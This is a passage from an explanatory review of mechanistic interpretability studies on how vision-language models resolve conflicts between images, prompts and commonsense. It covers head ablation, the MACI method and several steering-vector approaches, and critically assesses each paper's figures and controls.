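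If the false answer leads by 2 and the replacement cuts its lead to 1.4 (invented numbers), the head scores 0.6. Heads with positive scores are *driving heads*, which favor the false premise, and heads with negative scores are *resisting heads*. Jiang and colleagues call this path patching, but the method they describe replaces a head's whole output and measures the effect on the answer, which is closer to ordinary activation patching.

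Both kinds of head are mostly in the middle and late layers. The summed driving effects are on average 1.51 times as large as the summed resisting effects. They are also more spread out, with the top five driving heads accounting for 14.0% of the driving total and the top five resisting heads for 27.2% of the resisting total. Jiang and colleagues see this imbalance as one reason why models often follow the prompt instead of the image.

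The ratio of 1.51 is weaker evidence than it seems. If the effects of single heads roughly add up, the scores sum to the difference in $A$ between the two runs. A false premise nearly always makes the false answer more likely, so the driving effects will outweigh the resisting ones almost by construction. The concentration of the effects is more informative. Going by the averages, the five strongest resisting heads have about 1.3 times the combined effect of the five strongest driving heads, even though the resisting total is smaller.

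The resisting heads are not necessarily the ones that read the picture. Only the question differs between the two runs, so a resisting head must respond to that change. It might search the picture for the contradicted object, or it might just lower the false word's score, as the two GPT-2 heads do with "Google".

### What happens when these heads are removed?

Jiang and colleagues then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero while the models answered new questions. Removing driving heads made the models accept the false premise less often, and removing resisting heads made them accept it more often. When equal numbers of both were removed, the acceptance rate often returned to near its normal level or exceeded it, which fits the greater strength of the top resisting heads. Removing random heads changed little, though these were again drawn from all layers rather than from the same layers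 as the selected heads.

Jiang and colleagues chose the driving heads using questions about objects, but removing them from LLaVA-NeXT also reduced the acceptance of false premises about attributes from 65.4% to 33.0%, and about relations from 67.7% to 47.7%. In Qwen3-VL, the rate for relations fell by only 3.2 points.

Permanently removing heads could harm answers to ordinary questions, so the researchers also built MACI, a method that removes the driving heads only when it detects a conflict. The detector is a simple classifier that takes the average output of 40 resisting heads just before the model answers. It recognises object conflicts well, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95. In the table, "accuracy" refers to the neutral questions:

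| Model | False premise accepted, normally | Driving heads removed | With MACI | Accuracy, normally | Accuracy with MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28.83% | 22.50% | 24.10% | 78.18% | 77.73% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 30.51% | 25.93% | 26.39% | 74.68% | 74.60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 44.39% | 22.43% | 26.24% | 71.85% | 69.95% |
| InternVL3 8B | 69.03% | 42.87% | 46.83% | 73.46% | 68.80% |
| LLaVA 7B | 86.35% | 66.13% | 67.58% | 63.39% | 56.90% |

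MACI keeps most of the effect of permanent removal. It lowers accuracy by less than 2 points in three models, by 4.7 in InternVL3 and by 6.5 in LLaVA. These losses are uncertain because they depend on which language model graded the answers. With a different grader, the loss in LLaVA was only 1.5 points, but the loss in Qwen3-VL was 2.2 points, compared with almost none under the original grader. Jiang and colleagues don't give the accuracy after permanent removal, so it isn't clear how much accuracy loss the detector prevents.

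The grader also rated answer quality from 0 to 4. With MACI, this rating fell slightly in four models and stayed the same in Qwen3-VL, so some answers may have stopped following the premise without becoming correct.

### Copying a number from the prompt

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies a milder version of the same failure. The researchers showed three models a picture of, for example, three waterlilies and asked them to describe the *four* waterlilies. They used only pictures in which the model had counted the objects correctly when asked directly.

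With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. With more than four, they increasingly followed the prompt, in up to 80–90% of cases, and a model described one picture of nine cats as showing fifty-nine. The models were also less confident in their counts for these larger groups. As with the blurred pictures, the models seem to follow the text mainly when the image gives weak evidence, although in LLaVA-OneVision the correlation between confidence and following the prompt was only 0.1.

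The researchers then replaced the output of each head with its average over all token positions, and looked for heads whose replacement restored the true number. Removing three heads in Qwen2-VL, or ten in each of the other models, had a very large effect:

| Model | Prompt's number, before | Prompt's number, after | True number, before | True number, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
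| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Random heads from the same layers lowered the share of answers with the prompt's number by at most 6 points. Ordinary counting hardly got worse. The same heads also mattered when the prompt gave a false colour for an object from Visual CounterFact. The share of answers consistent with the false colour fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

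This is partly a loss of copying. The prompts wrote the number as a digit, and after the heads were removed the models mostly wrote it as a word. But in the colour task Qwen2-VL became more likely to keep the prompt's phrasing, writing "the yellow banana" in reply to "the purple banana". All three models could still repeat a whole sentence on request when it agreed with the picture. So the heads can't be necessary for copying in general, but they seem to matter for carrying a particular claim from the prompt into the answer.

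After the removal, the image also received a larger share of the models' attention. In the layer with the largest change, that share rose by 12 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision, 5 in Qwen2-VL and 4 in Janus-Pro. The increase may be a result of the better answers rather than their cause, because the researchers measured attention from the words of the reply, and the replies had changed.

### Why the attention patterns didn't explain these heads

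The heads' attention patterns are a poor guide to what they do. In LLaVA-OneVision, the most influential head attends almost entirely to nearby text. The corresponding head in Janus-Pro attends almost entirely to image tokens, and the one in Qwen2-VL attends to both. None of them attends strongly to the number, yet removing any of them makes the model more likely to give the true count. Classifying heads by attention alone would therefore mislabel the Janus-Pro head as one that favors the answer shown in the image.

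Attention patterns don't show how later layers use a head's output. This matters a lot here because the most influential head in each model is in the first layer. Seven of the top ten heads in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL are in that layer. These heads can affect the answer only through the many layers that follow.

Their position is surprising, since most other experiments point to middle and late layers. The results probably differ because the researchers changed each head at every token position, while Lietzow and colleagues, for example, changed heads only at the last one. A first-layer head could alter how the model represents "four waterlilies" at the positions of those words, and later heads would then carry the result to the last position. An experiment that changes heads only at the last position would find only the later heads.

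Half of the top ten heads are the same in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which have different vision encoders but share the language model Qwen2. This suggests that the models inherited these heads from text training, as LLaVA-1.5 seems to have inherited its hallucination heads from Vicuna.

### Detecting a conflict without resolving it

A model might follow a false caption because it doesn't detect the contradiction. Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, using LLaVA-OneVision and simple pictures, such as a blue circle with the caption "an image of a red circle". From layer 10 onwards, a linear classifier could detect from the last token position whether the image and caption disagreed. The researchers tested the classifier on colours it hadn't seen in training and included captions that named the colour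 of a different shape without contradicting the image, so it couldn't succeed by memorising or counting colour words.

The classifier detected the conflict from attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, so information about the conflict isn't confined to one type of layer. But even when the signs of a conflict were equally clear, the model sometimes answered from the image, sometimes answered from the caption, and sometimes gave both answers similar probabilities.

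Nguyen and colleagues next compared how much each head attends to the colour word and to the image. In some heads, attention differed depending on whether the image and caption conflicted. In a mostly separate group, it differed depending on whether the answer followed the image or the caption. Both groups are mainly after layer 15, but the differences linked to detecting a conflict peak in earlier layers than those linked to resolving it. The researchers conclude that the model probably uses different mechanisms to detect and resolve a conflict.

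This is plausible, but the comparison is correlational, and the attention patterns revealed little about the heads that copy numbers, so the claim needs a causal test. MACI gives a reason to doubt it, because Jiang and colleagues could detect conflicts about equally well from resisting heads and driving heads. The heads that influence the outcome therefore also contain information about the conflict.

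The model's choice is also very sensitive to the prompt, so it evidently doesn't come from a fixed preference for one source. Nguyen and colleagues picked LLaVA-OneVision because it was the most balanced between image and caption of the three models they tried. But when Pan and colleagues used the same 5,600 pairs and asked for a short answer, LLaVA-OneVision followed the image in 97.6% of cases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the share of image answers in Qwen3-VL from 93.1% to 37.9%, but raised it in Qwen2.5-VL from 6.9% to 79.1%.

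### Attention can serve either side

Pan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that attention can support both answers. They ran four models on the image alone, on the text alone, and on both in conflict, then patched single heads from each single-source run into the conflict run. They selected the 30 heads that most reliably moved the answer towards the image when patched from the image-only run and towards the text when patched from the text-only run.

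Next, they raised these heads' attention scores for one source and lowered them for the other, without replacing any of their outputs. The results for Qwen3-VL on 2,000 conflicts between photographs and descriptions:

| Heads changed | Towards the image: image answers | Towards the image: text answers | Towards the text: image answers | Towards the text: text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.25% | 42.20% | 47.25% | 42.20% |
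| 30 selected heads | 79.50% | 5.25% | 1.25% | 86.75% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers | 54.75% | 34.90% | 38.50% | 50.55% |
| All heads | 77.10% | 6.10% | 1.05% | 86.70% |

In the strongest head, the change multiplies the relative weight of one source by about $e^{60}$, which practically hides the other source from that head, so the experiment doesn't show how these heads divide their attention in normal use. But changing 30 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them, so the choice between the two sources in this model seems to depend mostly on a small group of heads. Pan and colleagues selected heads that can carry either answer, so their result doesn't rule out other heads that support only one answer, like the promotion heads in Qwen2.5-VL.

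A few heads thus matter here as they do in commonsense conflicts, and most of the experiments again find them in the middle and late layers. But attention no longer supports only the image's answer. In commonsense conflicts, attention layers probably favour "blue" over "red" because "blue" is in the input and the usual colour isn't. When the text also supplies an answer, attention brings in that answer too. The role of the MLP layers changes similarly. In *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, they amplify an answer that the prompt supplies. When Paraselli and colleagues stated a falsehood about a named building, it affected the model largely by changing what the MLP layers output at the name.

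The image-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3 may still specialise in processing images, because they attend to the image far more than the average head. To test this, researchers could show both models a photo of a dog with the caption "a photo of a cat" and block those 20 heads from attending to the image. If the models then answered "cat" more often, that would suggest the heads carry image content whether it conflicts with the prompt or with commonsense. If nothing changed, their role would be narrower, perhaps limited to conflicts with commonsense.

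## What happens when these parts are used to steer the answer?

Steering can change many commonsense answers to match the image, and some image-based answers to match commonsense, without retraining the model. But it often works best at layers other than the one where the answer becomes visible, and its success is weak evidence about which parts normally determine the answer.

### A vector made from two questions

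A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal vector to push its output in a chosen direction. Golovanevsky and colleagues made theirs from the two questions in Visual CounterFact. They showed a model each altered picture twice, once with a "this" question and once with a "most" question. At the last token position of layer $\ell$, they averaged the difference over all $D$ pictures:

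$$S^{\ell} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h^{\ell}_{i,\text{this}} - h^{\ell}_{i,\text{most}}\right)$$

Adding $S^{\ell}$ at the last position, in several consecutive layers, steers the model towards the image. Subtracting it steers the model towards commonsense.

Suppose the internal vectors had only two entries, with these invented values. For a blue strawberry, the "this" question gives (3, 1) and the "most" question gives (1, 2), so the difference is (2, −1). For a green ambulance, the difference is (4, −1). The steering vector is the average of these differences, (3, −1). If a "most" question about an orange fox gives (0, 2), adding the steering vector changes it to (3, 1).

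The subtraction cancels whatever both runs encode about the picture. Averaging should remove most of the preference for "blue" over "red", because that preference is specific to the strawberry. This leaves mainly the effect of asking about "this" instead of "most", and the model still has to get the colour from the picture.

The table shows how many answers the vectors changed in the intended direction, and in which layers they worked best:

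| Model | Conflict | Towards the image | Layers | Towards commonsense | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | Colour | 89.9% | 16–19 | 57.2% | 11–18 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Size | 66.9% | 10–18 | 27.6% | 14–23 |
| Qwen2-VL | Colour | 93.6% | 18–21 | 56.8% | 17–22 |
| Qwen2-VL | Size | 85.5% | 17–24 | 52.4% | 11–22 |
| Janus-Pro | Colour | 94.0% | 17–20 | 46.3% | 16–19 |
| Janus-Pro | Size | 71.4% | 15–18 | 45.2% | 17–21 |

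On average, steering towards the image worked for 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers. Another version of the paper gives 99.3% and 80.8%, but only the lower figures match these results for single models.

Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that overriding commonsense is easier than restoring it. But the two directions may not be comparable, because the researchers steered only inputs that the model had answered wrongly. Steering toward the image was presumably tested on "this" questions, which each model got wrong for about 100 recoloured objects, and steering toward commonsense on "most" questions, with 300 to 360 wrong answers per model. The researchers also note that wrong answers to "this" questions are typically near misses, such as gold for orange. Some of the 92.5% may therefore be cases where steering corrected the shade rather than cases where the image overrode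 commonsense.

These percentages also don't measure the main side effect, because only wrong answers were tested. A vector that corrects 90% of them might also make some right answers wrong.

### Does this show that the MLP layers decide?

The researchers computed their vectors at the MLP blocks, but this doesn't show that the choice between the answers happens in the MLP layers. By the time an MLP layer runs, attention layers have already moved information about the question and the picture to the last position, and the MLP layer's output depends on that information. Once the vector is in the residual stream, it can affect every later attention head and MLP layer.

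Much of the effect probably goes through later attention heads. Adding the vector increased attention to the image more than changing the colour question from "most" to "this" did. The increases were up to 40% with the vector and 13.1% with the changed wording in LLaVA-NeXT, 21.8% and 12.8% in Qwen2-VL, and 19.5% and 11.7% in Janus-Pro.

Researchers could test this by adding the vector and then blocking the last position from attending to the picture in later layers. If LLaVA-NeXT no longer answered "blue", the vector would work mainly by making later heads read the colour. If the model still answered "blue", the colour would already have reached the last position or would be arriving through the question tokens.

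When Ortu and colleagues rescaled the attention of selected heads, the large shifts were towards commonsense, the opposite of the pattern here. But their models usually favoured the image word already, which left little room to push them further towards it. The easier direction seems to depend a good deal on which answers the researchers try to change.

### Steering well before the crossover

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues made a vector by changing the picture instead of the question. Using 200 training examples, they averaged a layer's vectors over all token positions, then subtracted the average for ordinary pictures from the average for recoloured ones. They multiplied the difference by a strength between 0 and 3 and added it at every token position.

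They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a vector into many features, with only a few active at once. They strengthened the 50 features most associated with recoloured pictures and weakened the 50 most associated with ordinary ones. Then they added only the resulting change to the model's own vector. In pilot tests, replacing the vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction had lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

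The table gives the results at the best layer for each model, on 293 examples not used to make the vectors:

| Model | Method | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Single vector | 12 | 86.0% | 87.4% | 6 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Autoencoder | 4 | 86.0% | 88.1% | 6 | 0 |
| InternVL2 | Single vector | 3 | 83.6% | 87.0% | 16 | 6 |
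| InternVL2 | Autoencoder | 3 | 83.6% | 87.4% | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL | Single vector | 6 | 88.4% | 91.8% | 11 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL | Autoencoder | 3 | 88.4% | 90.4% | 8 | 2 |

The gains of 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points are modest and probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers tried five layers and several strengths, including a strength of zero, which leaves the model unchanged. If they chose the best setting on these same 293 examples, the reported score could not have been lower than the unchanged model's, even if the method were useless.

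In InternVL2, steering helped more at early layers than at late ones. The single vector added 3.4 points at layer 3 and 2.4 points at layers 6 and 13, but nothing at layer 19 and only 0.3 points at layer 26. The autoencoder added 3.8 points at layer 3 and at most 0.3 at layer 26. The paper calls layer 26 the crossover, although the average crossover it reports for this model is about layer 21 of 32. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the single vector did almost nothing at layer 19 or layer 26.

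The layer where a preference becomes visible isn't necessarily the best place to change it. The crossover is measured at the last position, but around that depth most of the colour information is still in the image tokens. Changing those tokens at layer 3 can affect nearly all later processing, while at layer 26 few attention layers remain to pass the change on.

Earlier layers aren't always better for steering, because the best layer depends on what information the vector carries and which token positions receive it. For colour, the best layers for steering LLaVA-NeXT and Janus-Pro towards the image with the question-based vector come after their average crossovers, at about layers 13 and 11. That vector carries information about the question and works at the last token position, while the picture-based vector has no effect when added only there.

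The content of the vector may also explain why the success rates differ. Qwen2-VL got about 34 of the 293 examples wrong, and the picture-based vector corrected 11, roughly a third. In the other experiment, the question-based vector corrected 93.6% of the model's wrong colour answers. An average over many recoloured objects can't specify a particular colour such as blue or green, so it may carry little more than a sign that the picture looks unusual. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues don't report what happens when they add it to ordinary pictures, where such a sign could be misleading.

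### Pointing attention at the right part of the picture

Researchers can also steer attention towards the evidence without adding a vector. *CounterCount* tests this on its altered pictures, such as a giraffe with five heads, where average accuracy is 49.5%. Of the wrong answers, 77% give the usual count, and this happens more often when a part is missing than when one has been added. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question makes almost no difference, so recognising the animal in the picture seems enough to trigger its usual number of legs.

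In Qwen3-VL-8B, the last position gives the altered parts 35.2% more attention when the answer is right than when it is wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference is 19.6%. To test whether attention affects the answer, the researchers changed the attention weight $A_j$ of each token $j$ in selected heads:

$$\tilde{A}_j = \frac{\gamma_j A_j}{\sum_k \gamma_k A_k}$$

$\gamma$ is 2 or 3 for image tokens that cover the altered part and 1 for text tokens. For the other image tokens it is either 1, which still lets the head attend to them, or 0, which stops it from doing so. If a head gives the altered part 2% of its attention, a factor of 3 raises this to about 5.8% when the other tokens keep a factor of 1. Unlike the head rescaling by Ortu and colleagues, this intervention makes no weight negative and the weights still add up to one, so it is gentler.

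The researchers changed the 5%, 7% or 10% of heads that best distinguish the annotated part from the rest of the picture. The table compares the results on altered pictures with those of three simpler changes:

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Answers with the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the altered part | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
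| Telling the model that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Letting the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |

Redirecting attention to the altered part of the image improved all 14 models, by 0.9 to 5.8 points, so some of them had evidence they weren't using. But the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model and describe the result as an upper bound. A short instruction in the prompt helped at least as much, and people still did far better, scoring 97.5%. Either inattention to the altered part explains only a small share of the errors, or this intervention is too weak to show how many it explains. The intervention also requires someone to mark the altered part beforehand, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a practical remedy.

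### One vector for both directions

A model should be able to use an image when the question calls for it and ignore it otherwise. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing or Knowing?* with WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 examples, such as a picture of the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. The prompt tells the model either to consider only the image or to ignore it. An example counts as correct only if the image answer scores higher under the first instruction and the commonsense answer scores higher under the second.

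A model that ignores the instruction scores zero on this test, and random guessing scores 25%. Six models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, averaged 14.7%. Loss of image information doesn't explain the low average. A network trained to redraw pictures from the final-layer image tokens of three models preserved an altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of the drawings.

The unmodified models followed both instructions too rarely for activation patching, so the researchers fine-tuned them on conflicts about space and time. They then swapped attention outputs at the last position between the two instructions. In each model, swapping these outputs in a band of at most 12 layers, mostly in the middle to upper part, was enough to switch the answer. They didn't run the same search on MLP outputs, so this result can't show whether attention matters more than MLP layers.

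Next, they trained a vector $u$ of length 1 so that exchanging only the part of $h$ that lies along $u$ would exchange the answers. To steer a model, they set that part to a fixed value $c$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

With invented numbers, if $u$ is (1, 0), $h$ is (4, 2) and $c$ is −3, the new vector is (−3, 2). One value of $c$ steers towards the image and another towards commonsense. The researchers used the vector in the original models, without fine-tuning and without either instruction in the prompt:

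| Condition | Both answers right | Right when the image should count | Right when it should be ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, with instructions | 14.7% | 45.7% | 68.9% |
| Learned vector, no instructions | 37.7% | 54.7% | 77.6% |
| Fine-tuned models, with instructions | 52.7% | 62.5% | 88.4% |
| Random vector, no instructions | 5.9% | not given | not given |

The learned vector improved both directions by about 9 points, so neither seems much easier here. It also worked beyond the space and time conflicts it was trained on. But these figures come only from comparing the scores of two candidate answers. When the models had to write the expected answer exactly, they got both answers right 8.2% of the time with instructions and 17.9% with the vector.

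The random vector may score below 14.7% because it has little effect, which is a simpler explanation than Li and colleagues' view that it disrupts the models. Without instructions the two prompts are identical, so a vector with no effect would produce the same answer twice and score zero. The random vector is therefore a useful control for the learned one, but its low score isn't evidence of disruption.

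### Finding a change and controlling it

*Prior Directions* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the best description of an internal change also gives the best control over it. Four models had to locate something on a screenshot while the prompt gave an outdated location, so the image conflicted with the text. The researchers compared the vectors at the last position with those from a run where an irrelevant sentence replaced the outdated location, then looked for a few directions that capture most of the differences.

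On new examples, 32 directions, or 0.78% of the vector's dimensions, captured 49.7% to 64.0% of the change, measured by squared length. When the researchers shuffled which runs they compared, the resulting directions captured only 38.3% to 51.1%. They then used 16 directions of each kind to undo part of the change in 66 cases where the outdated text had caused the error. Directions from matched runs restored the right answer in 60 cases, those from shuffled runs in 59, and random changes of the same size in 7.

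The worse description gave nearly the same control because both methods changed these particular vectors in similar ways. The result would be stronger if 59 of 66 weren't already close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference. The method also needs a second run of every example without the outdated text, so it can't correct a model that has only the misleading prompt.

The steering methods also differ in how thoroughly the researchers checked for damage:

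| Method | What changes | Directions tested | Check for side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Last position, mostly middle to late layers | Both | None on right answers |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | All positions, early layers | Towards the image | Counts spoiled answers on recoloured pictures |
| *CounterCount* | Attention to the altered part | Towards the image | Overall accuracy on altered pictures |
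| Li and colleagues | One direction at the last position | Both | Requires both answers to be right |

Successful steering shows that the rest of the model responds to the change, but not that the model normally makes its choice there, or even that it normally uses the same signal. Li and colleagues, who trained their vector to change answers, claim only that a vector can control the trade-off, not that the original models were already steerable. Ablation is better evidence of what a model normally uses, because it removes something the model itself produced. Failed steering is also weak evidence, since a layer may matter even if one particular vector has no effect there.

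### When is following the image the wrong goal?

If someone shows a model a photograph of a three-legged dog and asks how many legs dogs usually have, the right answer is "four". Steering the model towards the image would make it more likely to answer "three".

This error is common with "most" questions. LLaVA-NeXT gets only 37.9% of them right when the picture shows a false colour, so permanently steering it towards the image would probably lower its accuracy. Steering it towards commonsense would help more. If the 57.2% success rate applies to all its wrong answers to these questions, and no right answers become wrong, accuracy would rise to about 73%. Golovanevsky and colleagues don't report whether steering turns right answers wrong, so 73% is a best case.

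A useful steering method would have to respond to the wording of the question. Steering only when the model detects a conflict, as MACI does for false premises, wouldn't be enough, because a blue strawberry contradicts commonsense whether the question is about "this" strawberry or "most" strawberries. Researchers can check whether a method responds to the wording with the paired test in WhatIfVis. An unfinished sentence such as "The wolf is howling at the" calls for neither the image-based answer nor the commonsense one, so there may be no right direction to steer in.
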